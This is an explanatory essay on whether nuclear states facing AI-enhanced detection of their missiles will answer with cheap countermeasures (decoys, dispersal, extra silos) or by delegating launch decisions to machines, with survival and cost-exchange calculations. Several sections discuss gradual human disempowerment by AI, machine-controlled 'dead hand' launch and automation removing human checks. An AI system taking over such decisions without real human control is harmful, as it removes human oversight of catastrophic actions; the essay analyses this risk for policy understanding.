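# Cheap Countermeasures or AI: How Nuclear States Can Answer Threats to Their Arsenals

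## The choice facing a nuclear state whose weapons can be found

Nuclear deterrence means preventing an attack by threatening to retaliate with nuclear weapons. The threat is credible only if enough of those weapons would survive an enemy's first strike, so nuclear-armed states bury, hide and move their weapons, and build spares. Over the past few decades, accurate missiles and better sensors have made these weapons harder to protect. Artificial intelligence (AI) may make protecting them harder still, because software can search satellite images and intercepted signals much faster than human analysts can.

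A hypothetical state has a hundred nuclear missiles, most of them on trucks that move between tunnels, garages and forest roads. Its intelligence service reports that within a few years a rival will probably be able to track most of those trucks at once. The government can make the missiles harder to find or destroy, with more trucks, dummy trucks, deeper silos or submarines. Or it can leave the missiles as they are and arrange to fire them sooner, with less time for people to think and perhaps with a machine deciding whether to launch. It can also do some of both. But if the government can't afford to hide and harden its missiles, or can't do it quickly enough, it will be strongly tempted to make launch faster and more automatic.

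### What has to survive

A counterforce attack targets an enemy's nuclear weapons and their command rather than its cities. A disarming strike is a counterforce first strike meant to leave the victim unable to inflict unacceptable damage in return. A second strike is retaliation after absorbing a first strike, and it is secure if the attacker cannot expect to prevent it. Survivability is the share or number of weapons that a state can expect to have left after an attack.

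An attacker can take away a state's second strike by destroying its weapons, cutting the networks that carry the order to fire, or building missile defences good enough to stop whatever the state still manages to launch. Nikita Lalwani, a former White House technology official, and Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace described these methods in an interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation that runs a podcast.

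How hard nuclear weapons are to destroy depends on where they are based. A silo, a reinforced underground shaft that holds a missile, can't move, so the missile survives only if incoming warheads land too far away to destroy it. During the Cold War, they usually did. In the Belfer Center's *Nuclear Deterrence in the Computer Age* (2017), Keir Lieber and Daryl Press estimate that a single warhead from an American submarine had about a 9 percent chance of destroying a hardened silo in 1985 and about a 90 percent chance by the time they wrote. The increase came from better missile guidance and more exact positioning of the submarines, so AI has contributed little to this part of the threat.

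A mobile launcher is a truck or rail vehicle that carries, raises and fires a ballistic missile. Unlike a silo, which is protected by concrete, it depends on concealment to survive. Russia and China both use road-mobile launchers. The United States has none, which Winter-Levy attributes to public unease about nuclear missiles on the highways. An hour after being spotted, a launcher may be far away, so an attacker must either track it continuously or bombard the whole area it could have reached. AI matters mainly because it could shrink that area.

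Ballistic missile submarines are even harder to find. Seawater blocks radar almost completely, so searchers have to rely mainly on sound, and the ocean is huge and noisy. According to Winter-Levy, one submarine can carry up to 200 warheads, so an attacker who misses a single boat may have gained nothing. Britain keeps its whole arsenal at sea, while the United States spreads its weapons over submarines, silos and bombers.

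Missiles that survive must still get past any missile defence. A land-based missile travels at about twenty times the speed of sound and takes roughly 30 minutes to fly between the United States and Russia or China. Lalwani thinks American interceptors would probably stop a lone missile, but that their hit rate would fall sharply against a barrage. The retaliating side can also send decoys with its warheads, and a decoy often costs much less than an interceptor. Winter-Levy mentions a figure of around $3.5 trillion over 20 years for an American system that might block North Korea's long-range missiles but would certainly not stop an arsenal the size of Russia's.

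To deter an attack, a state needs only enough surviving weapons to cause damage that the attacker would find unacceptable. If a state with a hundred missiles loses ninety, it can still hit ten cities, and few gains would be worth that to an attacker. Winter-Levy describes this as the dominant academic view, in which an attacker who destroys 90 percent of Russian or Chinese weapons still faces devastation from the rest. US policy has long leaned towards a rival view, damage limitation, which holds that losing two cities is very different from losing twenty, so partial success is worth having. A chapter in *Deterrence and Arms Control in an Era of Rapid Technological Change*, from Japan's National Institute for Defense Studies (NIDS), describes optimists who hold that even a vulnerable arsenal deters strongly.

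How much damage a state considers unacceptable is a political judgment, and the threatened state has to guess its rival's threshold. If it is confident that ten surviving missiles are enough to deter the rival, it needs only modest repairs, but if it suspects the rival would risk ten cities in a desperate crisis, it will want far more. This uncertainty probably drives nuclear spending as much as any particular sensor does.

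The other course is to fire before the weapons are lost. Under launch on warning, a state launches after its sensors report an attack but before the warheads arrive. Infrared satellites detect the enemy's missiles, radars track them, and the leader decides in whatever remains of the missiles' 30-minute flight. This costs little for a state that already has the sensors, but a false alarm could start a nuclear war. Under predelegation, leaders authorise subordinate commanders in advance to launch if an attack kills the leaders or cuts them off. British submarines, for instance, carry a sealed letter that may contain the prime minister's instructions for such a case. Neither arrangement needs AI, and in both a person still decides whether to launch.

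### Using AI without handing over the decision

AI adoption covers any military use of AI, including research, design, sensing and advice to humans. Delegation of control is much narrower. It means letting a machine's output start or settle a military action without a timely and real human decision. A state that used AI to design a dummy truck with the heat and radar signature of a real launcher, but left every launch decision to people, would have adopted AI without delegating control.

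Early warning is one area where AI is being adopted. *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis* (Agahi, 2026) describes machine-learning software that Northrop Grumman, an American arms manufacturer, was developing in 2024 for the US Space Force. The software uses an object's speed, shape and altitude to estimate whether it is likely to be a missile, so that human operators, who still interpret the warning, can discard false tracks and focus on credible ones.

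One example of delegation is the "dead hand" that Goldstein and Salib (2025) imagine in *Nuclear Deterrence in the Age of AGI*, an arsenal set to launch automatically, perhaps unless someone sends a cryptographic abort code at regular intervals. If the codes stopped for any reason, the missiles would launch. The nearest historical case is Perimeter, a Cold War Soviet system. Horowitz (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, reports that by most accounts Perimeter would detect a nuclear attack and query the General Staff. If no answer came, it would transfer launch authority to local commanders and fire rockets that transmitted the launch order. Experts disagree about how it functioned and whether the Soviet Union ever fully deployed it. Perimeter contained no AI in the modern sense, so a state can delegate launch decisions without AI, and it can also adopt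 AI without delegating them.

In practice, it can be hard to distinguish delegating a decision to a machine from using its advice. Horowitz cites experiments by Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick in which people did a monitoring task with or without a very reliable, though imperfect, automated aid. Those with the aid did worse, because they missed events that it failed to flag and followed its advice even when their training and other fully valid indicators contradicted it. An officer who has only a few minutes and sees a machine verdict presented as near certain may be deciding in name only, which is why the definition of delegation depends on whether the human decision is timely and real.

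Governments have so far promised not to hand nuclear decisions to AI. The US Nuclear Posture Review of 2022 committed to keeping a "human in the loop" for all actions critical to a president's nuclear decisions, and in November 2024 China publicly agreed with the United States that humans must control nuclear weapons. ChinaTalk's *Nukes and AI* (2026), a discussion with two former US arms control officials, treats the agreement as only a starting point, and the Arms Control Association's *AI and Nuclear Command* (2026) calls for turning the broad principle into operational safeguards. For now, the Pentagon appears to face only mild pressure to give AI a nuclear role. Paul Scharre and Michael Depp, in War on the Rocks' *Nuclear Stability in the Age of AI* (2026), judge that nuclear uses of AI are "taking a back seat" to planning, intelligence analysis, operations and office work.

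### The argument that rivalry forces delegation

Promises of this kind may not hold if keeping them means losing. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) raises this worry more generally, arguing that humanity could lose its influence over the world without any AI seizing power. It argues that economies, cultures and states serve people fairly well partly because people vote and choose what to buy, and partly because these systems cannot run without human labour and thought. Once machines supply both more competitively, institutions have less reason to serve people, and people have less leverage to make them.

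Rivalry between states speeds this up. Kulveit and colleagues write that countries relying on humans for defence, economic development or regulation may be at a significant disadvantage against states willing to give more power to AI. They see particularly strong incentives to move early in military applications, economic planning and diplomacy. Automating the work of soldiers and police also removes a check inside the state, because people can refuse orders. Those who resist the pressure to reduce human involvement, they write, "will eventually be displaced by those who do not." Rules requiring human oversight would help for a while, but they forgo some of AI's benefits, tempt people to get round them and work poorly unless many countries adopt them. Kulveit and colleagues therefore expect such rules to serve mostly as stopgaps, though they think intervention is still possible.

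They build this case on the economy, culture and government in general rather than on nuclear forces. Nuclear rivalry is a natural place to test it, because the penalty for falling behind could hardly be larger. The nuclear version of the argument runs as follows:

1. AI makes disarming strikes more feasible.
2. A state that faces such a threat must respond.
3. No cheaper response, such as extra missiles, decoys or submarine patrols, suffices.
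4. The response that does work requires delegating control to machines.

So rivalry forces nuclear states to delegate.

The claim that AI makes disarming strikes more feasible has plenty of support. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) warns that AI-based intelligence could make it much easier to locate warheads, missiles and submarines, and that autonomous weapons could quickly knock out command systems. Leopold Aschenbrenner, whom Goldstein and Salib cite, expects superintelligent systems to find an adversary's nuclear weapons with sensors and disable them with billions of tiny drones. Goldstein and Salib are unsure about that, partly because physics limits how much usable sound travels through churning seawater. But "more feasible" is a modest claim, because a strike that was once hopeless could become more feasible and still be too reckless for a sane attacker to launch.

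A threatened state will probably respond, even if the optimists about vulnerable arsenals are right that it could sometimes wait safely. But it may have trouble noticing the threat. Millions of new sensors in the ocean would be hard to miss, but Winter-Levy points out that a rival could, without any outward sign, get much better at processing the intelligence it already collects. The state might then respond too late, or respond in advance to a capability that does not exist.

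The strongest argument that ordinary countermeasures will fall short is that new threats could develop faster than states can respond. *Preserving security in a world with powerful AI* (2025) gives the example of the first American Columbia-class submarine. Its construction formally began in 2020 and is scheduled to finish in 2031, and the class is meant to serve until late in the century. If AI speeds up science appreciably, new ways to defeat a submarine could arrive well before a single one is built. This is a serious argument about submarines, but it is much weaker against netting, dummy trucks and changes of driving routine, which take far less than eleven years to put in place.

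The step most often taken too quickly is from saying that a threatened state will respond to saying that it will delegate launch decisions to machines. Horowitz argues that fear of AI-accelerated conventional war could push states towards launch on warning and predelegation, and he suspects that the states least sure of their second strike will be the most tempted to automate. But people still make the decision under launch on warning and predelegation, though in worse conditions. For a state to move from those policies to machine control, the time to decide would have to become too short for people, or the attack would have to threaten everyone with authority to fire. Horowitz also gives reasons for militaries to hold back: they want control over their most destructive weapons, and a warning algorithm would have to learn from simulated data because no large record of real nuclear attacks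 exists. Goldstein and Salib list hardening alongside devolved launch authority and the dead hand, and reserve the riskier measures for a state that believes the threat is dire enough.

Lalwani and Winter-Levy reject the third premise, arguing that older and cheaper means are enough. A defender can cover roads with netting, build decoys or drive its launchers faster, and none of this requires AI as good as the attacker's. Each measure adds places to search or targets to hit, while the attacker has to succeed against launchers, silos and submarines at nearly the same moment, with no chance to rehearse against the real targets. Lieber and Press, who are much more pessimistic about the trend, agree that states can still deploy arsenals that survive a disarming strike, but they expect weaker countries with small arsenals to struggle to do so.

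If the rival claim is right, nuclear weapons are a partial exception to the mechanism in *Gradual Disempowerment*. A firm that is slower than its competitors loses customers even if it is good at its job, but a nuclear state can be far behind and still be safe if enough of its weapons survive. Winter-Levy's example is North Korea. The United States and South Korea outweigh it economically by a factor of about a thousand, yet they have had little success in coercing it. The exception would not apply to what *Gradual Disempowerment* says about jobs, culture or civil administration, and the world would still be dangerous. More launchers and decoys mean an arms race, faster driving means more accidents, and a nervous government may still give junior commanders the authority to launch.

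An automatic launch system might cost less than a fleet of submarines, but a government could still consider it the worst option once it accounts for the risk of accidental war. The useful measure of cost is the cost-exchange ratio, which is the amount an attacker must spend to offset each extra dollar the defender spends. If a $1 million decoy forces the attacker to spend another $3 million on surveillance and warheads, the ratio is three, and the defender can keep spending longer than the attacker can. A large enough AI lead might reverse that advantage. Otherwise, a defender can stay ahead of a richer rival without speeding up its launch decisions.

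## How the success and price of a disarming strike are calculated

To destroy a hidden missile, an attacker has to find it, distinguish it from a decoy, keep track of it, pass its location to a weapon, get the weapon there before the missile moves or is launched, and destroy it. Failure at any one of these six tasks can save the missile, so the overall chance of success is the chances at each task multiplied together. An attacker that succeeds 95 percent of the time at each task will destroy only about 74 percent of the missiles. To destroy 95 percent, it has to succeed about 99 percent of the time at each task. The attacker must then intercept any missiles that the victim still manages to launch.

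### Which tasks AI could make easier

AI could help most with finding, identifying and tracking targets. Image-recognition software can search far more satellite pictures for launchers than human analysts can. *A Stable Nuclear Future?* (Horowitz, Scharre and Velez-Green, 2019) suggests that machine learning could in principle help states locate and follow launchers and submarines, but notes that a disarming strike needs this information in real time. It also warns that false data can cause neural networks, the software behind most recent progress in AI, to make mistakes with high confidence. A defender who knew this could use decoys to cause such mistakes.

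Tracking improves when software combines reports from different sensors. *Stalking the Secure Second Strike* (Long and Green, 2015), a history of American efforts to find enemy nuclear weapons, describes a system that US forces used in Iraq to locate callers by merging telephone intercepts from ground antennas, aircraft and satellites. Long and Green think it would work equally well on signals from missile launchers. But software can only combine data that sensors have collected, so the attacker also needs enough satellites, drones and ground sensors to avoid long gaps in coverage.

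Planning software could speed up the next task, assigning weapons to moving targets. In 1988 an American analysis found that better procedures could cut the time needed to retarget ten Minuteman missiles, the main US land-based type, to just under 12 minutes. The missiles would still need about half an hour to reach Russia, and in that time a truck driving at 40 kilometres an hour could be 20 kilometres away. AI can't shorten the flight much, and it doesn't change the explosion, whose effect depends on the warhead's power, how close it lands and how strong the target is.

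Interception is currently the weakest part of a disarming strike. *Can AI Enable Nuclear Counterforce Strike?*, a Substack essay by pimpale, argues that a first strike is viable only if the attacker can shoot down whatever the strike misses, and calls current defences "grossly inadequate" for that. The essay says the United States has 44 interceptors, each with a 55 percent chance of hitting. AI could help with tracking incoming warheads and with manufacturing, but the attacker would still have to build the interceptors.

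### Counting the survivors

The number of weapons that should survive a strike, on average, is

$$E = \sum_i N_i\,(1 - f_i d_i)$$

where, for each type of weapon *i*, *N* is the number the defender has, *f* is the probability that the attacker finds and tracks one of them, and *d* is the probability that the attacker destroys it once it has been found.

If an attacker faces 50 mobile launchers, finds each one with probability 0.97 and destroys what it finds with probability 0.98, it destroys each launcher with probability of about 0.95. On average, 2.5 launchers survive. The chance of destroying all 50 is 0.95 to the 50th power, or about 8 percent. With 100 launchers, the chance of destroying them all falls to about 0.6 percent. To have a 50 percent chance of destroying all 50, the attacker needs a 98.6 percent chance against each launcher. To have a 90 percent chance, it needs 99.8 percent.

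The formula also shows how much better searching can help an attacker. Suppose the attacker finds only 60 percent of the 50 launchers and destroys 90 percent of those it finds, so 23 survive. If AI raises the share it finds to 95 percent, only about seven survive. But even perfect searching would leave five, because one weapon in ten would still fail or arrive too late.

Most large arsenals contain several types of weapon. Suppose that, along with its trucks, a country has 100 silos, each of which the attacker destroys with probability 0.96, and two submarines at sea with 12 missiles apiece, each of which the attacker sinks with probability 0.5. On average, four missiles survive in the silos, 2.5 on the trucks and 12 on the submarines, for a total of 18.5. The attacker's chance of destroying everything is about one in 3,000. If 18 missiles survived, each with one warhead and no decoys, 44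 interceptors with a 55 percent hit rate would still let almost three through on average.

### When weapons survive or die together

The 8 percent figure assumes that whether one launcher is destroyed is independent of what happens to the others, but real launchers share radios, codes, bases and driving routines. In the extreme case, the whole attack might depend on a single codebreaking operation that has a 95 percent chance of still working on the day. The attacker would then have a 95 percent chance of destroying all 50 launchers and a 5 percent chance of destroying none. The average number of survivors is still 2.5, but the chance of complete success rises from 8 percent to 95 percent.

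In a more realistic, intermediate case, the codebreaking has an 80 percent chance of working. If it works, the attacker destroys each launcher with probability 0.99, and if it fails, with probability 0.79. An average of 2.5 launchers survive again, and the chance of destroying all 50 is about 48 percent. But there is a one-in-five chance that the codebreaking fails, in which case about ten launchers would be expected to survive. Buying 50 more trucks with the same radios would do little to counter the codebreaking, while changing the radios on half the force might help a lot.

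A single discovery probably once came close to disabling much of the Soviet arsenal. Long and Green cite a report that American eavesdroppers found a flaw in Soviet communications that would have let the United States block launch orders to the missile forces, submarines and air force all at once. The Soviet Union apparently removed this opportunity at some point by fixing the flaw.

A fault shared by all the warheads can also ruin an attack. If a guidance error makes every warhead land slightly to the same side, aiming two at each silo doesn't help much. Engineers call this kind of error "bias." Leitenberg (2026) includes it among the constraints on a counterforce strike, along with unreliable weapons, timing and fratricide, in which one warhead's explosion destroys or deflects another.

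### The evidence that survivability is eroding

Lieber and Press (2017) argue in *The New Era of Counterforce* that technology is making it harder for states to hide and protect their arsenals. Cuts since the Cold War have also left fewer spare weapons. In their summary for the Belfer Center, they warn that further cuts could be destabilising because an attacker would have fewer targets to hit.

Their evidence on accuracy is strong. In his chapter for NIDS, Press writes that the most accurate American ballistic missile of the mid-1980s had a typical miss distance of 183 metres, and that by 2010 the average for US missiles was 90 to 120 metres. Two Minuteman warheads aimed at a Russian silo had about a 79 percent chance of destroying it in 1985 and have about a 96 percent chance now. Accuracy also makes it practical to aim three warheads at one silo. If an accurate warhead fails on the way,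 there is no explosion for the next one to fly through, and if it arrives, it destroys the silo and the next one isn't needed. If failures are independent, a third warhead per silo would cut the expected number of survivors among 100 silos from four to fewer than one.

The evidence on concealment is more historical. Lieber and Press note that for parts of the Cold War, the United States trailed every Soviet ballistic missile submarine at sea. Long and Green explain that underwater microphones could detect Soviet boats hundreds of miles away and direct American submarines towards them. In some cases, the American submarines then followed a boat for its entire patrol. In 1970 alone, they collided with the boats they were trailing at least three times. The Soviet Union responded with longer-range missiles that allowed its submarines to stay close to home, where its own navy could protect them.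 That made trailing much harder, though an American admiral who commanded the Pacific Fleet in the mid-1980s still felt able to do "something quite serious" to the Soviet submarine force at short notice.

Long and Green write that a Russian officer cited Western press reports of American satellites locating the SS-24, a Soviet missile carried on trains, by intercepting coded radio traffic between the trains and their command centres. They also reject the usual counterexample, the 1991 Gulf War, in which the United States flew about 1,500 sorties against Iraqi Scud launchers without one confirmed kill. They point out that American intelligence had not mapped the Scuds' hiding places before the war, that the Iraqis used landlines and couriers instead of radio, and that the pilots were using conventional weapons against a smaller vehicle.

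Long and Green make a good case that outside experts have repeatedly underestimated what intelligence agencies can find, but they don't claim that an American strike would have worked at any particular time. Much of the record is still secret, but even the government seems not to have hoped for a perfect strike. According to a declassified history from the National Security Agency, the American eavesdropping agency, the goal was to be able to destroy at least 50 to 75 percent of the Soviet mobile force. Against 50 launchers, that would leave about 12 to 25.

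Jan Ludvik, a security scholar in Prague, accepts that nuclear forces are generally becoming more vulnerable but thinks readers could overestimate how vulnerable hidden forces are. In *Article Review 88*, Ludvik (2017) notes that Lieber and Press have to rely on Cold War data for submarines because of secrecy, and that this data can't show how vulnerable modern submarines are. Their main analysis of mobile launchers covers North Korea's roads, and they acknowledge in a footnote that the results don't apply directly to Russia or China. Ludvik shares their expectation that small powers will struggle most. The argument that arsenals are becoming more vulnerable is therefore strongest for fixed targets and small countries, and weakest for large countries that keep their missiles moving.

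### How sure an attacker has to be

An 8 percent chance of complete success would deter most governments from attacking. People who think vulnerable arsenals can still deter make a stronger claim. The NIDS chapter quotes the political scientist Avery Goldstein, who writes that a nuclear state only needs to convince an aggressor that retaliation is possible, not that it is certain or even likely.

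An attacker's uncertainty about its own estimates strengthens the optimists' case. Suppose planners believe they can destroy each of 50 launchers with probability 0.95, but the real figure is 0.90. The average number of survivors is then five instead of 2.5, and the chance of destroying all 50 is about 0.5 percent instead of about 8 percent. Planners cannot learn from exercises which figure is right. A defender may therefore gain a lot from measures that make its rival less confident, even if those measures save few launchers on average.

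Pessimists reply that deterrence also has to work on an enraged or desperate enemy, who may compare being hit by two or three missiles with being hit by 50, rather than with peace. Press notes that nearly all nuclear states have sided with the pessimists when planning their forces, and that China was the main exception until recently. In the 1960s, American officials decided that their forces should be able to destroy 20 to 25 percent of the Soviet population and half of Soviet industry, according to the State Department's *Editorial Note*.

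History partly supports the optimists. Ludvik finds that in past crises stronger powers considered disarming strikes against small nuclear arsenals but never carried one out. He attributes this mainly to conventional deterrence, and partly to alliances, norms and geography, so the record doesn't prove that a small doubt about nuclear retaliation is enough to deter a strike. In *Counterforce Revisited*, Fetter and Glaser (2005) think planning to limit damage from a small arsenal could be worthwhile for the United States under narrow conditions, but they warn against relying on that ability to support a more assertive foreign policy.

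### What each side has to spend

A strike that looks feasible now may stop being feasible if the defender responds to better searching by buying more targets for the attacker to find. The cost-exchange ratio measures which side has the advantage in this competition. The usual version, the marginal ratio, counts only the defender's next dollar of spending. The total ratio compares everything the two sides have spent, including the attacker's cost of dealing with existing weapons.

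The Pentagon calculated both the success and the price of a disarming strike in the 1960s. *Damage Limiting* (1964) estimated how much the United States would have to spend to keep a given share of its industry intact in a nuclear war around 1970. The United States could build shelters, shoot down missiles and bombers, or destroy Soviet missiles before launch. The study calls all these measures "defence", but in the contest over the Soviet second strike, the United States was the attacker because it was trying to nullify the Soviet Union's ability to retaliate, and the Soviet Union was the defender. The table shows how many dollars the United States would need to spend for each Soviet dollar if the Soviet Union spent $15 billion.

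| US industry surviving | Marginal ratio, three Soviet missiles per site | Total ratio, three per site | Marginal ratio, one per site | Total ratio, one per site |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 0.9 |
| 50% | 0.9 | 0.9 | 1.8 | 1.6 |
| 60% | 0.9 | 1.9 | 2.0 | 2.6 |
| 70% | 0.9 | 3.3 | 3.0 | 4.3 |

With three missiles at each site and 70 percent of industry surviving, offsetting an additional dollar of Soviet spending cost the United States 90 cents, but overall it had to spend $3.30 for each Soviet dollar. The difference came from 250 Soviet missiles that the study assumed were on submarines or at unknown locations. American missiles couldn't hit those, so the United States could counter them only by defending its cities.

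Spreading the other missiles out, one to a site, more than tripled the marginal ratio at the same level of Soviet spending. This may slightly overstate the benefit of dispersal, because the study assumed the same price per missile whether or not the missiles were dispersed. Hiding missiles worked even better. When *Damage Limiting* raised the number of untargetable Soviet missiles from 100 to 250, the American cost of saving 60 percent of industry rose from $11 billion to $27 billion. At the study's price of $20 million each, the extra 150 missiles would have cost the Soviet Union $3 billion, so the United States would have had to spend more than five dollars for each dollar the Soviets spent.

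Glenn Kent, an Air Force general in the Pentagon's research office, led a larger study of the same question, which appeared in September 1964. Kent (2008) recalls in *Thinking About America's Defense* that it gave ratios of 0.8 if 70 percent of Americans were to survive and 1.7 if 90 percent were. His team then realised that the official exchange rate had overstated the cost of Soviet missiles. The corrected ratios were about two and probably six. Robert McNamara, the defence secretary, concluded that the United States would probably lose such a race and should avoid it. He preferred to seek a treaty limiting nationwide missile defences.

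These figures cover much more than a disarming strike. At the 70 percent level, Kent put only about $7 billion of the $28 billion budget into destroying Soviet missiles and submarines before they could fire, and most of the rest into missile defence and shelters. But an attacker who expects to miss some weapons also needs those defences and shelters, so the full price matters to a government that hopes to escape retaliation.

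In 1985, when President Reagan wanted to build a missile shield, his arms control adviser Paul Nitze turned the marginal ratio into a test. A missile defence was worth deploying only if it could survive an attack and adding more of it cost less than adding the missiles needed to beat it. By the same reasoning, an extra launcher or decoy to protect a missile force passes the test if it costs less than the additional searching and warheads needed to cancel it.

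AI could make that test harder to pass. Once a surveillance network watches every road, watching for one more truck costs almost nothing, so the attacker's cost of targeting each additional truck may fall to the price of a warhead or two, even though the network itself was very expensive. But raising an already high chance of destroying a target remains expensive. Kent remembers an Air Force general who wanted two warheads for every Soviet silo while claiming that each had a 90 percent chance of destroying it. Kent replied that the second warhead would then add only nine percentage points, for the same price as the first.

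Even a very good ratio is of little use if the new weapons arrive too late, so analysts also have to measure how long they take to build. If a defender needs five years to field more launchers and its rival can improve its tracking software in one, the defender could be exposed for four years. The danger is greatest for slow projects such as the Columbia-class submarine.

Attackers have also been slow. In July 1985, the year the Soviet Union deployed a new truck-mounted missile, the Reagan administration ordered an urgent programme to make such missiles targetable. The Minuteman force did not get faster retargeting until the 1990s. The Cold War ended before the United States could field the stealth drone it had planned to follow launchers with, and a successor became public only in 2009. Long and Green add that learning where launchers drive and hide takes years of continuous observation.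 AI could speed up the analysis, but a defender can make much of that knowledge out of date by changing its codes and patrol routes, which takes far less time than building new missiles.

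## More missiles, more silos and deeper silos

Silos are the easiest nuclear targets to find. A rival can watch their construction by satellite, so AI-assisted searching adds little to the danger. More silos can still help a defender, because the attacker has to aim at least one warhead, and usually two, at each. How much they help depends on how likely a warhead is to destroy a silo and how many warheads the attacker can spare.

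### Why accuracy defeats concrete

Analysts usually estimate the chance that one warhead destroys one silo as

$$P = 1 - 0.5^{(R/M)^2}$$

*P* is the single-shot kill probability. *R* is the lethal radius, the greatest distance at which the explosion still destroys the silo. It is larger for more powerful warheads and smaller for stronger silos. *M* is the median miss distance, or circular error probable, which is the distance from the silo within which half of all warheads land. The formula assumes that misses scatter evenly around the silo in a bell-shaped pattern and that every warhead works.

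Suppose a warhead must land within 183 metres of a silo to destroy it. Press gives 183 metres as the median miss distance of the best American missile of the mid-1980s, so one of its warheads would have a 50 percent chance of destroying the silo. If the median miss fell to 100 metres, within the range he gives for American missiles by 2010, the chance would rise to 90 percent.

Strengthening silos offers limited protection against more accurate missiles because, close to a nuclear explosion, halving the distance multiplies the blast pressure by roughly eight. Bringing the chance of destruction back down to 50 percent would require shrinking the lethal radius from 183 metres to 100, so the silo would have to withstand about six times the pressure. If the attacker then halved its miss distance again, the silo would have to withstand a further eight times the pressure, and by then it might be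 inside the crater. The defender also has to rebuild each silo separately to counter a guidance improvement that threatens all of them.

Concrete did give Soviet missiles some protection. *Would US and Russian nuclear forces survive a first strike?* (Rodriguez 2019) cites a 2001 study by the Natural Resources Defense Council, an American environmental group, in which a 335-kiloton American warhead had a 66 percent chance of severely damaging a Soviet silo built around 1966 but only a 39 percent chance against one built around 1975. By the formula, the newer design cut the warhead's lethal radius by about a third, so reducing the missile's miss distance by the same fraction would have cancelled the gain.

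### What 320 silos cost an attacker

Suppose a state has 320 silos, each holding one single-warhead missile, and each incoming warhead has a 0.9 chance of destroying the silo it targets. China is adding slightly more silos than that, 350, according to *Is the Hunt Back On?*, an analysis by the Washington think tank CSIS.

| Warheads aimed at each silo | Warheads spent | Missiles surviving on average | Warheads spent per additional missile destroyed |
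|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 320 | 32 | 1.1 |
| 2 | 640 | 3.2 | 11 |
| 3 | 960 | 0.3 | 111 |

With one warhead per silo, 32 missiles survive, which is more than almost any government would risk. With two, about three survive. The second round uses as many warheads as the first but destroys only about 29 more missiles, because most of its warheads hit silos that the first round already destroyed. Even with both rounds, the attacker has only a 4 percent chance of destroying all 320 missiles, assuming that the silos survive or fail independently.

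These numbers are too favorable to the attacker. Rodriguez quotes Lieber and Press as expecting modern ballistic missiles to miss or fail 20 to 30 percent of the time. If each warhead had a 75 percent chance of destroying its target, two warheads per silo would leave 20 missiles, and even three would leave five. In the Natural Resources Defense Council's model, 720 American warheads severely damaged all but 24 of Russia's 360 silos. Another 360 warheads severely damaged only seven more, or about 51 warheads for each extra silo.

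An attacker that could see which silos had survived could get the same result with about 352 warheads instead of 640, by firing one at each of the 320 silos and then a second at only the 32 or so still intact. AI might help by assessing the damage within minutes. But the second round would still have to fly through dust and debris, and the victim could launch the surviving missiles in the meantime.

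If the defender doubles its force to 640 silos, the attacker needs 1,280 warheads, and about six missiles survive instead of three. The attacker therefore needs two more warheads for each additional silo, but the defender would have to build 100 more silos to expect one more surviving missile.

Many more missiles survive if the attacker runs short of warheads. An attacker with only 640 warheads for 480 silos can aim two at each of 160 silos and one at each of the other 320. About 34 missiles then survive, ten times as many as before, although the defender has built only 50% more silos. So the value of an extra silo depends mostly on the size of the attacker's stockpile.

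Li and Wu (2024), in *U.S. strategy of damage limitation vis-à-vis China*, make a similar point about warheads in general. They estimate that the United States has 5,244 warheads in total and China has 500, and argue that changing either number by half would have little effect on how many Chinese weapons survived an American first strike. They conclude that China has to rely on other methods, such as hiding some of its weapons. This is probably right as long as the United States has warheads to spare, but threatening several rivals at once can use up even a large arsenal.

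Kristensen, Korda and colleagues (2026) estimate in *United States Nuclear Weapons 2026* that the United States had about 1,770 deployed warheads in February 2026. About 400 were on land-based missiles, 970 on submarine missiles and 300 at bomber bases, and 100 were bombs in Europe. The attack on 320 silos would use 36 percent of all deployed warheads, or 47 percent of those on ballistic missiles.

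In an attack on China, submarines would probably have to launch most of the American warheads. Kristensen and colleagues doubt that even the next, longer-range American land-based missile could reach China without flying over Russia. At about 90 warheads per submarine, launching 640 warheads would take the full load of seven submarines, and only eight to ten are usually at sea. CSIS estimates that if the United States had to keep half of its deployed arsenal in reserve against Russia, an attack on China's forces would use too many warheads.

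Extra silos use up more of an attacker's nuclear warheads only if the attacker needs nuclear weapons to destroy them. CSIS also cites technical studies in which very accurate conventional American cruise missiles were about as lethal to silos as nuclear warheads, though these missiles lack the range to reach silo fields deep inside China. If conventional weapons could destroy the silos from farther away, the attacker could keep its nuclear warheads for other targets.

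Unless the government fires its silo missiles before the attacking warheads land, silos do more to increase the number of warheads an attack requires than to save missiles. That still has some deterrent value. An attacker that has used a third of its deployed warheads on one rival is weaker against another, and it can't credibly call 640 nuclear explosions a limited strike.

### Empty silos and the MX shelters

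A state can force an attacker to use even more warheads by digging more silos than it has missiles to fill. Suppose only 80 of the 320 silos hold missiles. An attacker that knows which silos are full needs 160 warheads to aim two at each, but one that doesn't know has to target all 320 silos, which takes 640. In both cases, fewer than one missile survives on average.

The empty silos save missiles only if the attacker can't use 640 warheads against the silos. With 160, it could hit half of the silos once each, and about 44 of the 80 missiles would survive. The defender would save those 44 without buying more missiles, as long as the attacker didn't know which silos were empty.

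Keeping that secret is difficult, because missiles need guards, maintenance and occasional replacement, all of which leave traces. The United States keeps 50 spare silos that it could reload. When the Air Force took a silo out of service in Wyoming in 2025, Kristensen and colleagues saw in commercial satellite images that activity there had changed markedly since mid-August, and judged that the silo was very likely already empty. The Air Force wasn't trying to deceive anyone. But software that compared thousands of such images might learn to distinguish full silos from empty ones, so the defender would have to send convincing crews and vehicles to the empty ones too.

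The most ambitious version of this idea was the US Air Force's plan, under President Carter, to hide 200 MX missiles, each with ten warheads, among 4,600 shelters in Nevada and Utah. The Soviet Union would have had to attack 23 shelters for every missile. If each Soviet warhead had a 0.9 chance of destroying a shelter, firing one at every shelter would still have left about 20 missiles, carrying 200 warheads.

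The Office of Technology Assessment's *MX Missile Basing* (1981), a study for the US Congress, concluded that the plan would fail if the Soviet Union continued to add warheads. To keep up with recent trends, the United States would need about 350 missiles and 8,250 shelters by 1990. Because shelters took so long to build, it would have to choose how many to build before it knew what the Soviet Union was building.

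Missile defence could have improved the missiles' chances of surviving. The office studied a short-range interceptor system that would shoot down the first warhead aimed at each MX. Since the Soviet Union wouldn't know which shelters held missiles, it would have to aim a second warhead at every shelter, including the thousands without missiles. But the defence units would have had to look exactly like the missiles and decoys and keep working close to nuclear explosions. The United States would also have had to amend or leave the treaty that limited missile defences.

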